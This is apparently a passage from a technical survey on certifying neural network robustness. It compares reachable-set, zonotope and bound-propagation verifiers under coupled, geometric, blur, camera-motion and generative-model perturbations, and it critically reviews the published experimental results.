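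The question is especially important for DeepZ because it is also a zonotope method, and its algorithm can start from the free set without any loss. The first linear layer then gives the same zonotope in DeepZ and RsO, and the two differ only in how they handle unstable neurons. Existing software may have accepted only boxes, though.

There is, however, a way in which RsO could have earned some of the lead. RsO splits the zonotope at unstable neurons and tries to narrow the range of each coefficient in each piece. For the piece where neuron d is positive, it can narrow coefficient j only if

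u_d < 2|g_{j,d}|,

where u_d is the neuron's highest input and g_{j,d} is the generator's contribution to that neuron. One generator therefore has to account for a large share of the neuron's range.

That seldom happens on a cube. If 30 generators each contribute an amount g, the neuron's input ranges from c_d − 30g to c_d + 30g, and the condition requires the upper end to be below 2g. Only one in 30 of the values of c_d that make the neuron unstable satisfies it. Splitting then produces more pieces, each hardly smaller than the original.

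On a free set, the shared shift can outweigh the noise terms. For a first-layer neuron with the same 30 weights as before and ε = 0.1, the shift contributes 0.4 and the noise terms together contribute 0.3, so the neuron's range is c_d ± 0.7. The condition now holds whenever c_d is below 0.1, which covers 57% of the c_d values that make the neuron unstable. By symmetry, the same is true of the negative piece.

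So even if every certifier received the right set, the arithmetic predicts roughly the pattern in the results, with RsO close to the other methods on cubes and better on coupled sets, though it doesn't predict the size of the lead. An interface that discarded the coupling would produce the same pattern, and the published results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Why RsU led over PGD

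The attack comparison does not have this ambiguity. Kopetzki and Günnemann projected PGD onto the input zonotope after every step, so the attack searched the correct set. Apart from rounding errors, every failure RsU finds is genuine, so if RsU finds a failure at a test point where PGD finds none, PGD has missed it.

The study doesn't report how many steps or random restarts PGD used, so the strength of the attack is unclear. It also ran PGD on the features instead of the coefficients. If the attack used signed steps, as PGD often does, the projection may have turned darkening steps into brightening ones, as described in the theory section.

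The classifiers are small enough for a much more thorough search. A free set on 30 features has 31 coefficients, and only one matters for large changes. An attacker could try 1,000 evenly spaced values of the shared shift and use the gradient to choose the noise at each value. That takes a few thousand evaluations of a network with about 15 neurons. Such a search could still miss a counterexample, but RsU would have to outperform it before anyone could conclude that gradient attacks are weak on these sets.

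### A billion random samples

Kopetzki and Günnemann also compared their methods with random sampling on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder worked on full MNIST images and had hidden layers of 60, 30 and 60 neurons. The input set was a cube with ε = 0.001.

The sampling method ran the network on a billion corners of the cube. For every output pixel, the study then compared the range of sampled values with the ranges from RsO and RsU. The sampled ranges were about half as wide as RsU's. Since RsU's set lies inside the true reachable set, sampling missed at least half of the true range. RsO and RsU gave similar ranges, so both must have been close to the true range. This is the study's best evidence that the two approximations are tight, although it comes from a very small perturbation and a network that is not a classifier.

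Sampling fails because there are many inputs. Suppose an output depends linearly and equally on n pixels, each of which moves up or down by ε at random. Most of the changes cancel, so the output typically moves by √n units, where one unit is the effect of a single pixel. The largest movement among a billion samples is about 6√n, while the true maximum is n. Sampling therefore finds a fraction 6/√n of the range, which is 21% for 784 pixels and 50% for 144. An output that depends mainly on about 144 pixels would give the reported result.

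A gradient attack does not have this weakness. At ε = 0.001 the network is probably close to linear over most of the cube, so one signed gradient step should come near the extreme value of an output pixel. Searching for both the minimum and maximum of all 784 outputs would take 1,568 steps. The experiment gives good reason not to rely on random corners in high dimensions, but it doesn't show that RsU finds more than a gradient search would.

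Sampling would also do much better on the free sets. With 31 coefficients there are only about 2.1 billion combinations of extreme values, and a billion random draws would cover more than a third of them.

### What happens in larger networks

RsO's running time rises linearly with the number of pieces, so Kopetzki and Günnemann also tested the two limits on that number described earlier. On the Fashion-MNIST classifier with five layers of 30 neurons, raising the limit on pieces made from a single zonotope produced more proofs. Raising the limit on the total number of zonotopes helped up to 10,000 and made no difference after that.

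RsO enforces the first limit by replacing any zonotope that would need too many pieces with the smallest surrounding box and keeping the non-negative part. This discards every dependence between the neurons of that layer, which is a problem for coupled sets. The autoencoder experiment allowed 100 pieces, so seven unstable neurons in one layer, with up to 128 sign patterns, would have been enough to trigger the replacement.

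DeepZ also loses precision as more neurons become unstable, but it keeps the shared coefficients. On a network with hundreds of unstable neurons per layer, it could easily preserve more of the coupling than RsO with a limit. RsO's lead with about 15 neurons might then shrink or reverse.

### Scores for individual classes

The study also used the margins to see which classes a network confuses. For the breast tissue data, fibro-adenoma, mastopathy and glandular tissue were not robust against one another, but the data set's creators consider confusion among these three classes minor. Carcinoma was robust against every other class, so a single verdict of "not robust" would have been misleading. On Fashion-MNIST, pullovers were less robust against tops and coats than against trousers, dresses, sandals, bags and boots.

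The tissue result is based on very few samples. The test sets were balanced, so the 30 points across six classes include only five carcinomas. Even if all five are robust, up to 45% of all carcinomas could still be non-robust at the usual 95% confidence level. Other certifiers allow the same kind of analysis because they also bound the margin against each rival class separately.

Kopetzki and Günnemann also compared RsO's scores with the network's own confidence as ways to flag unreliable predictions. RsO flagged 75.0% of the unreliable predictions and confidence flagged 71.4%, a difference they call a significant improvement. Confidence had higher overall accuracy, at 90.7% against 89.5%. The two detection rates are consistent with as few as 28 unreliable predictions, in which case the improvement would be a single image.

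### A rerun that would settle the question

The original networks are suitable for a decisive rerun precisely because they are so small. A mixed-integer program with at most 20 binary variables should solve each case exactly, so the true answer would be known for every test point. The comparison could then report how many cases each method leaves undecided. The rerun would need four changes:

- Each certifier receives the free set twice, once as its enclosing box and once through a linear layer that maps the 31 coefficients to the features. The difference between a certifier's two results measures the effect of the interface. Any lead that RsO keeps in the second version comes from its treatment of ReLU.
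- PGD works on the coefficients, with a stated number of steps and many restarts, alongside the search over the shared shift described above.
- The PCA step becomes the first layer of the image classifiers. PCA is linear, so this costs no precision, and the perturbation can then be a real change in pixel brightness.
- The same tests run on networks of increasing size, with and without limits on the number of zonotopes, to find out where RsO loses its advantage.

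The first change matters most and requires the least work. If the other tools match RsO once they are given the coefficients, adding a linear layer to an existing certifier is enough to handle coupled sets, without a new method. If RsO still performs better, splitting has a real advantage on such sets and would be worth adding to other tools.

### Training with reachable sets

A reachable set can also help to train a more robust network. The margins from RsO and RsU are differentiable, so a training program can calculate how each weight affects them. Kopetzki and Günnemann add a penalty to the usual loss:

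L = L_pred + max_b ReLU(−s_b).

Here L_pred is the ordinary classification loss and s_b is the smallest margin against class b over the reachable set. The penalty applies only to inputs that the network already classifies correctly. If the margins against two rival classes are 0.5 and −0.3, the penalty is 0.3. Once every margin is positive, the penalty is zero, so it doesn't push the network to be more robust than the chosen set requires.

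The experiments compared normal training, training with the penalty from the start, retraining (adding the penalty to an already trained network), and mixup (training on blends of pairs of examples). On Fashion-MNIST, all three alternatives to normal training improved robustness on cubes, boxes and free sets, and retraining beat mixup on all three shapes. Accuracy was 91% with normal training, 92% with the penalty from the start, 93% with retraining and 94% with mixup, so the gains in robustness came with no visible loss of accuracy here.

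The loss of accuracy is easier to see in the regression experiments, where the network predicts a number. The penalty in these experiments applies when the range of an output is wider than the range of the inputs. It made the reachable sets smaller, but test error rose from 0.20 to 0.24 on an abalone data set and from 0.12 to 0.18 on one about aircraft wing noise. Kopetzki and Günnemann say that accuracy did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with the 50% increase in error on the wing noise data.

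Koller and colleagues developed the idea further for classifiers. They object that earlier methods reduce the output set to one worst case and train on a single gradient from it, which discards most of the information in the set. DiffAI, for example, encloses the outputs in a zonotope but uses it only to bound the worst-case loss. Interval bound propagation does the same with intervals, whose large approximation errors can restrict the network too much. SABR reduces those errors by propagating a smaller input region, but its networks need branch and bound for verification.

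Their own method encloses the outputs in a zonotope and gives every output in it a different gradient. The loss has one part for the position of the zonotope, which improves accuracy, and one for its size, which improves robustness. The gradients for size point towards the centre, so each training step pulls the outputs together. The loss generalises an established one that balances accuracy against robustness to attacks.

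The aim is a network that is both robust and easy to verify. Networks trained on attacked images can resist attacks well, but a certifier may still fail to verify them because its approximation errors add up from layer to layer. Smaller sets limit these errors. Koller and colleagues report robustness competitive with that of the other training methods, on networks that a polynomial-time certifier can verify without splitting. Robust training is also hard to judge by the number of proofs alone, since that number can rise either because the network has fewer counterexamples or because its enclosures are tighter.

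The experiments use only L∞ balls as perturbation sets, so they offer no evidence about coupled changes. Extending them looks simple, because the zonotope operations work for any generators and the program could start from [δI, ε·1] instead of εI. But training on the coupled set would probably produce a different kind of network. For a linear margin with weights w, the size of the output set is proportional to ε‖w‖₁ on the ball and to δ‖w‖₁ + ε|Σwⱼ| on the coupled set. Training on the ball therefore shrinks all the weights, while training on the coupled set mainly pushes their sum towards zero, which makes the classifier insensitive to brightness but still lets it respond strongly to differences between pixels.

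## Evidence from image transformations: brightness, blur, rotation and camera motion

Kopetzki and Günnemann tested coupled sets on 30 compressed features, which offers little evidence about real lighting or movement. Other researchers use full images and changes that a camera can produce. Most of them compare descriptions of the perturbation set, and the choice of description often determines whether a proof succeeds. They rarely compare certifiers.

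### From parameters to pixel bounds

Nearly all of these studies follow the same procedure:

1. Choose a small box of parameters, such as rotation angles from 0° to 1°.
2. Write the value of each pixel as a function of the parameters.
3. Find one linear function that stays below each pixel's value on the whole box, and another that stays above it.
4. Pass these bounds to a certifier together with the network.
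5. Repeat for the next box until the boxes cover the full range.

For a parameter vector κ, the bounds on pixel j have the form

a_j·κ + b_j ≤ x_j(κ) ≤ a′_j·κ + b′_j.

All pixels share the same κ, so a certifier that receives the bounds in this form keeps most of the coupling between pixels. If it receives only the lowest and highest value of each pixel, it works on a box and loses the coupling.

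The gap between the two functions measures how many extra images the description adds. For some changes the gap is zero.

### Brightness, bias fields and blur

A brightness shift b gives x_j = c_j + b, which is already linear in b. The contrast change from the first section is linear in its factor s. A bias field, a smooth variation in brightness across an image, also fits if it is a polynomial in the pixel's position (u, v):

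x_j = c_j(1 + a₁u_j + a₂v_j + a₃u_j² + …).

The positions and the original pixel values are fixed, so x_j is linear in the coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025) note in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* that earlier researchers verified networks against all these changes by adding suitable layers in front of the network.

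Blur is less obvious because it replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The table of weights is called a kernel, and applying it across the image is a convolution. Brückner and Lomuscio let every kernel entry vary linearly with a strength z, from no blur at z = 0 to full blur at z = 1. For a 3 × 3 kernel and camera shake along a 45° diagonal, the centre weight is 1 − 2z/3, the top-right and bottom-left weights are z/3, and the others are 0.

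Take a pixel of value 0.9 whose top-right neighbour is 0.3 and whose bottom-left neighbour is 0. Its blurred value is

0.9(1 − 2z/3) + 0.3(z/3) + 0(z/3) = 0.9 − 0.5z.

In general, if P is the full blur kernel and P∗c is the fully blurred image, then

x(z) = c + z(P∗c − c).

The program computes the fully blurred image P∗c once. The perturbation set is the line segment between the sharp image and P∗c, which is a zonotope with a single generator. One linear layer with one input can represent this set. When the kernel's weights are non-negative and sum to 1, every blurred value is a weighted average of existing values, so no pixel needs clipping at black or white.

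The segment depends on what "blur strength" means. For a horizontal shake over five pixels, z = 0.5 gives the weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. A shorter shake over three pixels would give 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, which is not on the segment. The parameter z measures how much of the fully blurred image is mixed in, not how far the camera moved.

Some blur models are not linear in their natural parameters. *veriFIRE* (2026), a study of an industrial wildfire detector, used a sensor manufacturer's formula that is nonlinear in the spread of the blur. The researchers trained a small network to approximate the formula and placed it in front of the detector. Its inputs are the target's two offsets, its intensity and the blur spread, and its output is a 5 × 5 patch of pixels. A proof for the combined network applies to the real sensor only to the extent that the approximation is accurate. The researchers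 consider the approximation error negligible compared with the sensor's own noise.

### Why rotation is different

When an image rotates by an angle θ, the pixel at position (i, j) from the centre takes its value from the source point

(i cos θ + j sin θ, −i sin θ + j cos θ).

This point usually falls between four pixels of the original. Bilinear interpolation, the usual choice, weights the four values by how close the point is to each. If the point lies a fraction s across the square and a fraction t up it, the new value is

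(1 − s)(1 − t)p₀₀ + s(1 − t)p₁₀ + (1 − s)t p₀₁ + st p₁₁.

The sines, the cosines and the product st make this function nonlinear. When the point crosses into the next square, the function depends on a different set of four pixels, so it has a kink there.

A sideways shift is simpler and shows the same difficulty. Suppose three neighbouring pixels in a row are black (0), white (1) and grey (0.4). As the image shifts by t pixels, with t going from 0 to 2, the first pixel's value rises from 0 to 1 and then falls to 0.4. The table compares three descriptions of this curve, with the area measured between the lower and upper bounds.

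| Description | Lower bound | Upper bound | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| One line on each side | 0.2t | 1 | 1.6 |
| Two pieces above | 0.2t | the smaller of t and 1.6 − 0.6t | 0.8 |

The two-piece bound follows the curve exactly from above, but it cannot remove the area between the curve and the straight line joining its ends, because any convex set that contains the curve also contains that line. Splitting the range at t = 1 removes this area, because the curve is straight on each side of the split. A verifier can therefore tighten the description by using either better-shaped bounds over a wide range or simple bounds over many narrow ranges. The main experiments on rotation differ in which of these they use.

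### From sampled bounds to sound ones

To find the best line below a curve, DeepG, which Mislav Balunović and colleagues introduced in 2019, first solves the easier problem of finding the best line below finitely many points on the curve, then corrects the answer. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) describe the method in three steps in *Certified geometric robustness*.

DeepG first samples angles and computes the pixel's value at each. It then uses a linear program to find the line that stays below all the samples and is closest to them on average. The pixel's value may still fall below the line between samples.

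Second, it computes a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change.

Third, it divides the range into cells of width h and applies the grid argument from the theory section to the gap in each cell:

gap(θ) ≥ gap(midpoint) − Lh/2.

The lowest of these limits over all the cells holds for the whole range. If it is −δ, lowering the line by δ gives a sound lower bound. Where a cell's limit is too loose, DeepG splits the cell and computes new limits for the parts. It finds the upper bound the same way.

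In one test on handwritten digits, Cohen and colleagues give L as 29 per radian, or about 0.5 per degree, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Dividing a range of 1° into 250 cells makes each cell 0.004° wide and Lh/2 about 0.001, so ensuring soundness reduces precision very little.

GeoRobust could only estimate L because it needed a bound on how fast the network's margin changes, while DeepG needs one only for a pixel's value. In a 28 × 28 image, the source point of a corner pixel moves by about a third of a pixel per degree of rotation, and interpolation limits how much the value can change over that distance. A program can compute a valid L from these facts without using the network.

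Semantify-NN, the method of Mohapatra and colleagues, represents the rotation as a series of layers, and the certifier bounds each sine, cosine and absolute value separately. The errors in these bounds add up, so the method has to split the range of angles very finely. Cohen and colleagues left Semantify-NN out of their experiments because earlier work had found it less precise than DeepG and slower than FGV, a later tool that uses intervals and runs on graphics processors.

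### Better bounds for wide ranges

In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues replaced the single line on each side with several. They fitted each line to the samples in its own part of the range, but required it to hold at every sample in the whole range, and then applied the Lipschitz correction. Their experiments used two lines on each side.

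The experiments used 50 MNIST digits and three networks from the verification competition, with 30 minutes per image and without splitting the range. The certifier was VENUS, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. The table gives percentages of images, and the remainder are undecided.

| Network and change | One line: proved | One line: counterexample | One line: undecided | Two pieces: proved | Two pieces: counterexample | Two pieces: undecided |
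|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, rotation 10° | 20 | 2 | 78 | 48 | 0 | 52 |
| Convolutional, shear 0.2 | 18 | 0 | 82 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Convolutional, scaling 1.3 | 0 | 4 | 96 | 10 | 4 | 86 |
| Convolutional, translation 0.15 | 0 | 2 | 98 | 32 | 0 | 68 |
| Six-layer, rotation 15° | 0 | 12 | 88 | 2 | 32 | 66 |
| Six-layer, shear 0.5 | 0 | 16 | 84 | 0 | 68 | 32 |
| Six-layer, scaling 1.3 | 0 | 24 | 76 | 0 | 78 | 22 |
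| Six-layer, translation 0.2 | 0 | 26 | 74 | 2 | 74 | 24 |
| Two-layer, rotation 5° | 26 | 74 | 0 | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Two-layer, shear 0.2 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 26 | 74 | 0 |

On the convolutional network, the second piece more than doubled the number of proofs, and yet at least half of the cases stayed undecided.

A counterexample from VENUS may not be a real transformed image, because VENUS searches all images that satisfy the bounds, including some that the transformation cannot produce. On the two-layer network with one line, VENUS decided every case and reported a counterexample to the shear for 80% of the images. With two pieces, it proved 26% of the images robust, so at least three of the 40 earlier counterexamples were not sheared digits. Some of the remaining counterexamples may not be sheared digits either. If we count only proofs as settled, more than 70% of the shear cases on this network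 remain open until someone runs the network on actual sheared images.

Batten and colleagues attribute the additional counterexamples found for the six-layer network to the tighter bounds. The search found more because it reached a result before the time limit more often. The tighter set lies inside the looser one, so it cannot contain more counterexamples.

They also compared their results with DeepG's published ones. On CIFAR-10, for rotations and shears of 2, the share of images proved robust rose from DeepG's 54.2% to 66.0%. VENUS with a single line per side reached 65.0%, so most of the gain came from the stronger certifier and from constraining pixel values to between 0 and 1. On MNIST with rotations up to 30°, the share was 87.8% for DeepG, 90.8% with one line and 92.9% with two pieces. Both of these tests did split the range, which left less room for the second piece to improve the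 result.

### Simple bounds for many narrow ranges

Batten and colleagues avoided splitting because each part requires another call to a slow certifier. Cohen and colleagues sped up both the bound computation and the certifier enough to make splitting practical. Their tool, Super-DeepG, computes the same kind of bounds as DeepG but replaces the two slow steps.

The best line below the samples must touch at least one of them, since otherwise it could move up. Super-DeepG therefore tries each sample, calculates the best slope for a line through it with a simple formula, and keeps the best result, so it doesn't need a linear program. For the Lipschitz correction, it divides the range into equal cells from the start and evaluates all cells for all pixels in parallel. It certifies the network with CROWN or a faster variant that partly uses intervals.

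| Network and range | Correct without change | DeepG: proved | DeepG: time per image | Super-DeepG: proved | Super-DeepG: time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° in steps of 1° | 98% | 98% | 210.72 s | 98% | 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° in steps of 1° | 74% | 65% | 2,389.70 s | 65% | 7.58 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1% in two steps | 79% | 69% | 248.13 s | 75% | 0.83 s |
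| CIFAR-10, shear ±2% in two steps | 72% | 69% | 278.29 s | 69% | 0.71 s |

The largest speedup is 526-fold. It comes from both better mathematics and better hardware, because DeepG does not support graphics processors and ran on a CPU. The distinction matters little to a user who has a graphics processor.

None of these tests includes an attack, so they give only an upper limit on the share of undecided images. That share is at most the share classified correctly minus the share proved robust, which is 9 percentage points for the CIFAR-10 rotations and zero for the MNIST rotations, where Super-DeepG proved every correctly classified digit robust.

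The comparison with Batten and colleagues' two-piece bounds used the same MNIST range. With steps of 6°, the two-piece bounds verified 91% of the images and Super-DeepG verified 86%. With steps of 1°, Super-DeepG reached 98%. This is the outcome expected from the sideways-shift example, since better-shaped bounds help over wide intervals but add little over narrow ones. The 91% figure comes from the earlier publication, which reports 28.3 seconds per image on different hardware.

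Splitting alone is not enough. FGV encloses the images from each tiny range in a box. On the CIFAR-10 rotations, its share of proofs rose from 6% to 23% as the steps shrank from 0.002° to 0.00002°. Shrinking them tenfold again left the share at 23% and took 443 seconds per image. Super-DeepG's proofs show that at least 65% of these images are robust. In exact arithmetic, a box around a small enough range is almost a single image, so FGV's share should have kept rising. Rounding errors are a plausible reason for the plateau, since the pixel ranges at the smallest step are only about a millionth wide. On networks trained specifically for FGV, both tools proved about the same share, but FGV took 0.002 seconds per image on MNIST, compared with 0.17 for Super-DeepG.

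Larger networks are still difficult to verify. On a competition network for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and had no geometric training, Super-DeepG proved 18% of the images robust to rotations of up to 5°. The network classified 59% of the images correctly, so up to 41% of all images (59% minus 18%) may be undecided. Super-DeepG proved 36% robust to scaling by up to 2% and 48% robust to shear of up to 2%.

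### Camera motion

When a camera turns or moves, nearby parts of the scene shift more than distant ones, which no combination of rotation, scaling and shear can reproduce. For a flat object such as a traffic sign or a runway, the change between two views is a homography, a mapping that keeps straight lines straight. Durand and colleagues write it as

H = K(R − t nᵀ/d)K⁻¹,

where K contains the camera's focal length and image centre, R and t are its rotation and movement, and n and d are the direction and distance of the flat surface. To find a pixel's source point, the program applies the inverse of H to the pixel's coordinates (u, v, 1) and divides the first two results by the third. The division produces the perspective effect.

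It also creates a problem for the Lipschitz step, because if the third number reaches zero, the source point goes to infinity and its speed has no upper bound. Durand and colleagues calculate the angle at which this happens for each pixel. In their settings the angle was always at least 72°, far outside the ranges they tested, so they could derive a valid L and reuse the piecewise-linear method of Batten and colleagues.

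They also improved that method, and measured the gains on plain rotations because the original does not support perspective. For rotations of 5°, the time to compute the bounds fell from 910 to 99 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and from 88 to 7 seconds per MNIST image. The bounds themselves improved much less, enclosing an area about 1% smaller at 5° and up to 7% smaller at 20°.

The robustness tests ran the certifier VENUS on competition networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (a set of German traffic signs), using 100 images from each dataset. The table gives the percentage of images proved robust when the camera turns by up to 5° or moves by up to 1 metre.

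| Camera change | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (turning the image in its own plane) | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (tilting up or down) | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw (turning sideways) | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Movement along x | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Movement along y | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Movement along z | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Over all six changes, none of the 600 MNIST cases ran out of time, but 2 of the CIFAR-10 cases (0.3%) and 178 of the GTSRB cases (30%) did, so these remain undecided for the enclosed sets. Durand and colleagues conclude that the networks can be highly vulnerable to camera motion. The traffic-sign networks may well be, but the figures don't establish how vulnerable they are because, as with the shears, a counterexample in the enclosed set may be an image that no camera position produces.

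Each enclosure also covers its whole range at once, without splitting it. On MNIST, the share of images proved robust to yaw fell from 76% for a range of 1° to 25% for 5° and 0% for 10°. Some of this fall must reflect real failures of the network, since a larger range contains more of them. But the enclosure also gets looser as the range grows, and Cohen and colleagues found that splitting a 6° range of ordinary rotation recovered many proofs. The percentages in the table are therefore best read as lower limits on robustness.

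Turning the camera also brings parts of the scene into view that the original image lacks, and the standard choice is to fill them with black. For CIFAR-10 and yaw of up to 2.5°, 34% of images were robust with black edges and 42% with edges that repeat or mirror the picture. So some of the failures come from the black border rather than the change of viewpoint. Mirrored edges made no difference for the traffic signs.

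Durand and colleagues also tested a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible during an aircraft's approach, which could inform the pilot's decision to continue or go around. The classifier had no robustness training. They could prove only 16% of the test images robust to camera movements of 10 centimetres, and 1% robust to turns of 1°. A landing aircraft constantly moves and turns by more than that, so a certification authority would learn little from such proofs even if they covered more images. The paper doesn't report how many of the remaining images had counterexamples and how many timed out, so it is unclear whether the classifier is not robust on them or the verifier could not prove that it is.

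The method assumes a flat scene in which nothing blocks the view. It doesn't need this assumption when the camera rotates in place, because objects at different distances then don't shift relative to one another.

### Blur itself and its bounding box

Blur is a cleaner test than rotation because its linear description contains only blurred images, so any counterexample a complete verifier finds is a real blurred image.

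Before Brückner and Lomuscio, the available method gave each pixel its own range, from the lowest to the highest value among its neighbours. Each range is as tight as possible for an arbitrary averaging kernel, but together the ranges also allow images in which every pixel is blurred with a different kernel. Even with 3 × 3 kernels, the method had proved at most 30% of images robust on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, and in the worst case none. Brückner and Lomuscio report that it proved no cases on their networks. With their own description of blur, in which z is the only input, they proved most cases for small kernels and weak blur.

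Duong, Le and colleagues compared the two descriptions in the most detail in *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*. Their tool, VeriS, puts the same kind of linear layer in front of the network and passes the combined network to an existing verifier, either NeuralSAT or α,β-CROWN. They applied motion blur at three angles to images from three competition networks, with a 30-second limit per problem. The table gives the NeuralSAT results for 540 problems at each strength.

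| Blur strength z | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | 96.9% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Up to 0.5 | 69.3% | 26.9% | 3.9% |
| Up to 1.0 | 37.4% | 54.4% | 8.1% |

Only 4% of the 1,620 problems stayed undecided, a far smaller share than in most of the rotation experiments. Having a single parameter also helps the search. With α,β-CROWN, splitting the range of z decided 77% to 81% of the blur problems, depending on the angle, while splitting neurons decided 65% to 70%. With similar filters on sound recordings and heart signals, splitting z decided 90% to 95% of the problems and splitting neurons 20% to 39%.

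*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* then repeats the problems with each perturbation set enclosed in a box. The verifier proved 1,099 of the 1,620 problems for the blur itself, but it found a counterexample in every box. In those 1,099 cases, the counterexample cannot be a blurred image, so the box gave a misleading answer for at least 1,099 problems (68%).

The theory predicts the direction of this result, but its size depends on a loose box. The researchers built the box by extending the older method, letting the kernel's entries vary between a common lower and upper limit. The tightest box would have been easy to find, because each pixel changes linearly with z and so takes its extreme values at the two ends of the range. In the earlier example, the pixel 0.9 − 0.5z stays between 0.85 and 0.9 for z up to 0.1, while its neighbours' values range at least from 0 to 0.9.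 The researchers acknowledge that their bounds may not be the tightest and that this may make the comparison unfair. Some of the weak-blur problems could probably be proved with the tightest box.

Even the best box loses the information about how pixels change together. The hue experiment by Mohapatra and colleagues gives a better idea of that loss. Proofs that worked on the hue parameter itself reached about twelve times as far as proofs that gave each pixel a separate range.

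VeriS also covers time-warping, which speeds up and slows down parts of a recording. Like the sideways shift, this is interpolation in one dimension. The weights have the form max(0, 1 − |k|), and |k| equals ReLU(k) + ReLU(−k), so ordinary layers can represent the warp exactly. These layers are large, however, and bring the networks to between 22 and 48 million neurons. Even with this exact encoding, the verifier proved 49% of 1,944 problems, found no counterexamples and left 51% undecided. It solved none before the researchers merged layers and replaced the absolute values with ReLUs.

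### Blur and noise together

A camera that shakes also has sensor noise, so the natural set combines one coupled change with small independent ones. Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, verify both at once with a tool called VeriDou. It gives each kernel entry its own variable z_i and each pixel its own noise term r_j:

x = c + Σ z_i(U_i∗c) + r.

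The kernel U_i has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so U_i∗c is the image shifted by a few pixels. The whole expression is linear and fits into one layer.

They compared four sets on five image networks: blur of variable strength along a fixed direction, blur with free kernel entries, and two sets that add noise of up to 0.04 to the free-entry blur, one on half of the pixels and one on all of them. The table sums their α,β-CROWN results over seven blur angles, with 2,100 problems per row.

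| Perturbation set | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel, variable strength | 53.0% | 28.5% | 18.5% |
| Free kernel entries | 43.4% | 41.2% | 15.4% |
| Free entries, noise on half the pixels | 25.4% | 57.0% | 17.5% |
| Free entries, noise on all pixels | 16.6% | 68.9% | 14.5% |

The extra counterexamples matter because many of them lie close to sets that had passed. A proof for one exact blur kernel gives little assurance about a slightly different kernel or the same kernel with some noise. Duong and colleagues present the extra counterexamples as a strength of their approach, but a larger perturbation set will normally contain more counterexamples, whatever the method.

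Not all of the counterexamples are realistic. Kernel weights normally sum to 1, which preserves an image's brightness, but VeriDou lets each entry vary independently. In the paper's example for blur angles between 0° and 45°, 11 entries can each be as large as 1/5, so their sum can reach 2.2. That would more than double the brightness of a plain grey area. Some of the failures may therefore involve strong brightening. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 would exclude these cases, but the box format that most verifiers accept cannot express that constraint.

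In a separate comparison, Duong and colleagues counted only counterexamples that scored as close to the original on a standard measure of visual similarity. Noise alone produced such counterexamples in 0% to 20% of cases, depending on the network. Free kernels with noise produced them in 24% of cases on a group of robustly trained networks, and in 65% to 99% on the other four. The visual similarity makes these failures harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that a shaking camera would produce them.

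### The missing zonotope and star-set comparison

DeepG uses DeepPoly as its certifier, the piecewise-linear bounds and the camera-motion experiments use VENUS, Super-DeepG uses CROWN, and the blur studies by Duong and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and VENUS. These certifiers rely on bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound. None is a zonotope or star-set tool, so the experiments cannot show whether RsO's lead on coupled sets also holds for real image changes.

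The sets would suit such tools well. A blur of variable strength is a zonotope with one generator. The set in VeriDou has one generator for each free kernel entry and one for the noise on each pixel, much like the set [δI, ε·1] that Kopetzki and Günnemann used. For a rotation over a narrow range, the bounds form a zonotope if the upper and lower lines for each pixel are parallel. One generator moves all the pixels with the angle, and a short generator for each pixel covers the gap between its lines. A star set can represent lines that are not parallel, the two-piece bounds, and kernel weights that must sum to 1.

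The fixed-kernel blur problems would be the best place to start testing an exact star-set method. The method would only have to follow a line segment through each network, and every counterexample it found would be a real blurred image. VeriS has already settled 96% of these problems, so most of the results could be checked against its answers.

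## Evidence from learned and text-based perturbation sets

The changes in the previous section all have formulas, but no formula describes snow on a street sign or all the ways to ask a chatbot whether it is human. For such changes, the perturbation set comes from a trained generative model or from a box around reworded sentences, as in the two competition benchmarks described in the first section. Existing tools can solve many of the resulting problems, but it is harder to establish how far the proofs apply to real snow or real questions.

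### Joining a generative model to the classifier

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, used a conditional variational autoencoder. In training, this network receives pairs of images, an original and a changed version. It learns to describe the change with a few latent numbers, eight in these experiments, and to rebuild the changed image from the original and those numbers. The part that rebuilds the image is the decoder D. Another part predicts the mean μ(x) and the spread σ(x) of the latent numbers for an image x. The perturbation set is

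S(x) = { D(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }.

To verify a classifier f on this set, the program joins the two networks:

h(z) = f(D(x, μ(x) + zσ(x))).

The image x stays fixed, so h has only eight inputs, and the certifier must prove that the label stays the same for every z in a small box around zero. This is the change of variables from the theory section, with a nonlinear network in place of the matrix G. It adds no images to the set, so a true counterexample for h is an image that the decoder produces.

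The certifier must also bound the decoder, whose last layer is hard to bound. That layer applies the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−t)) to every pixel value to keep it between 0 and 1, so a digit requires 784 sigmoids and a CIFAR-10 photograph requires 3,072. Unlike a ReLU, a sigmoid does not become linear when the verifier splits it into cases. The verifiers available in 2022 enclosed each sigmoid between fixed bounds and could not tighten them if the proof failed.

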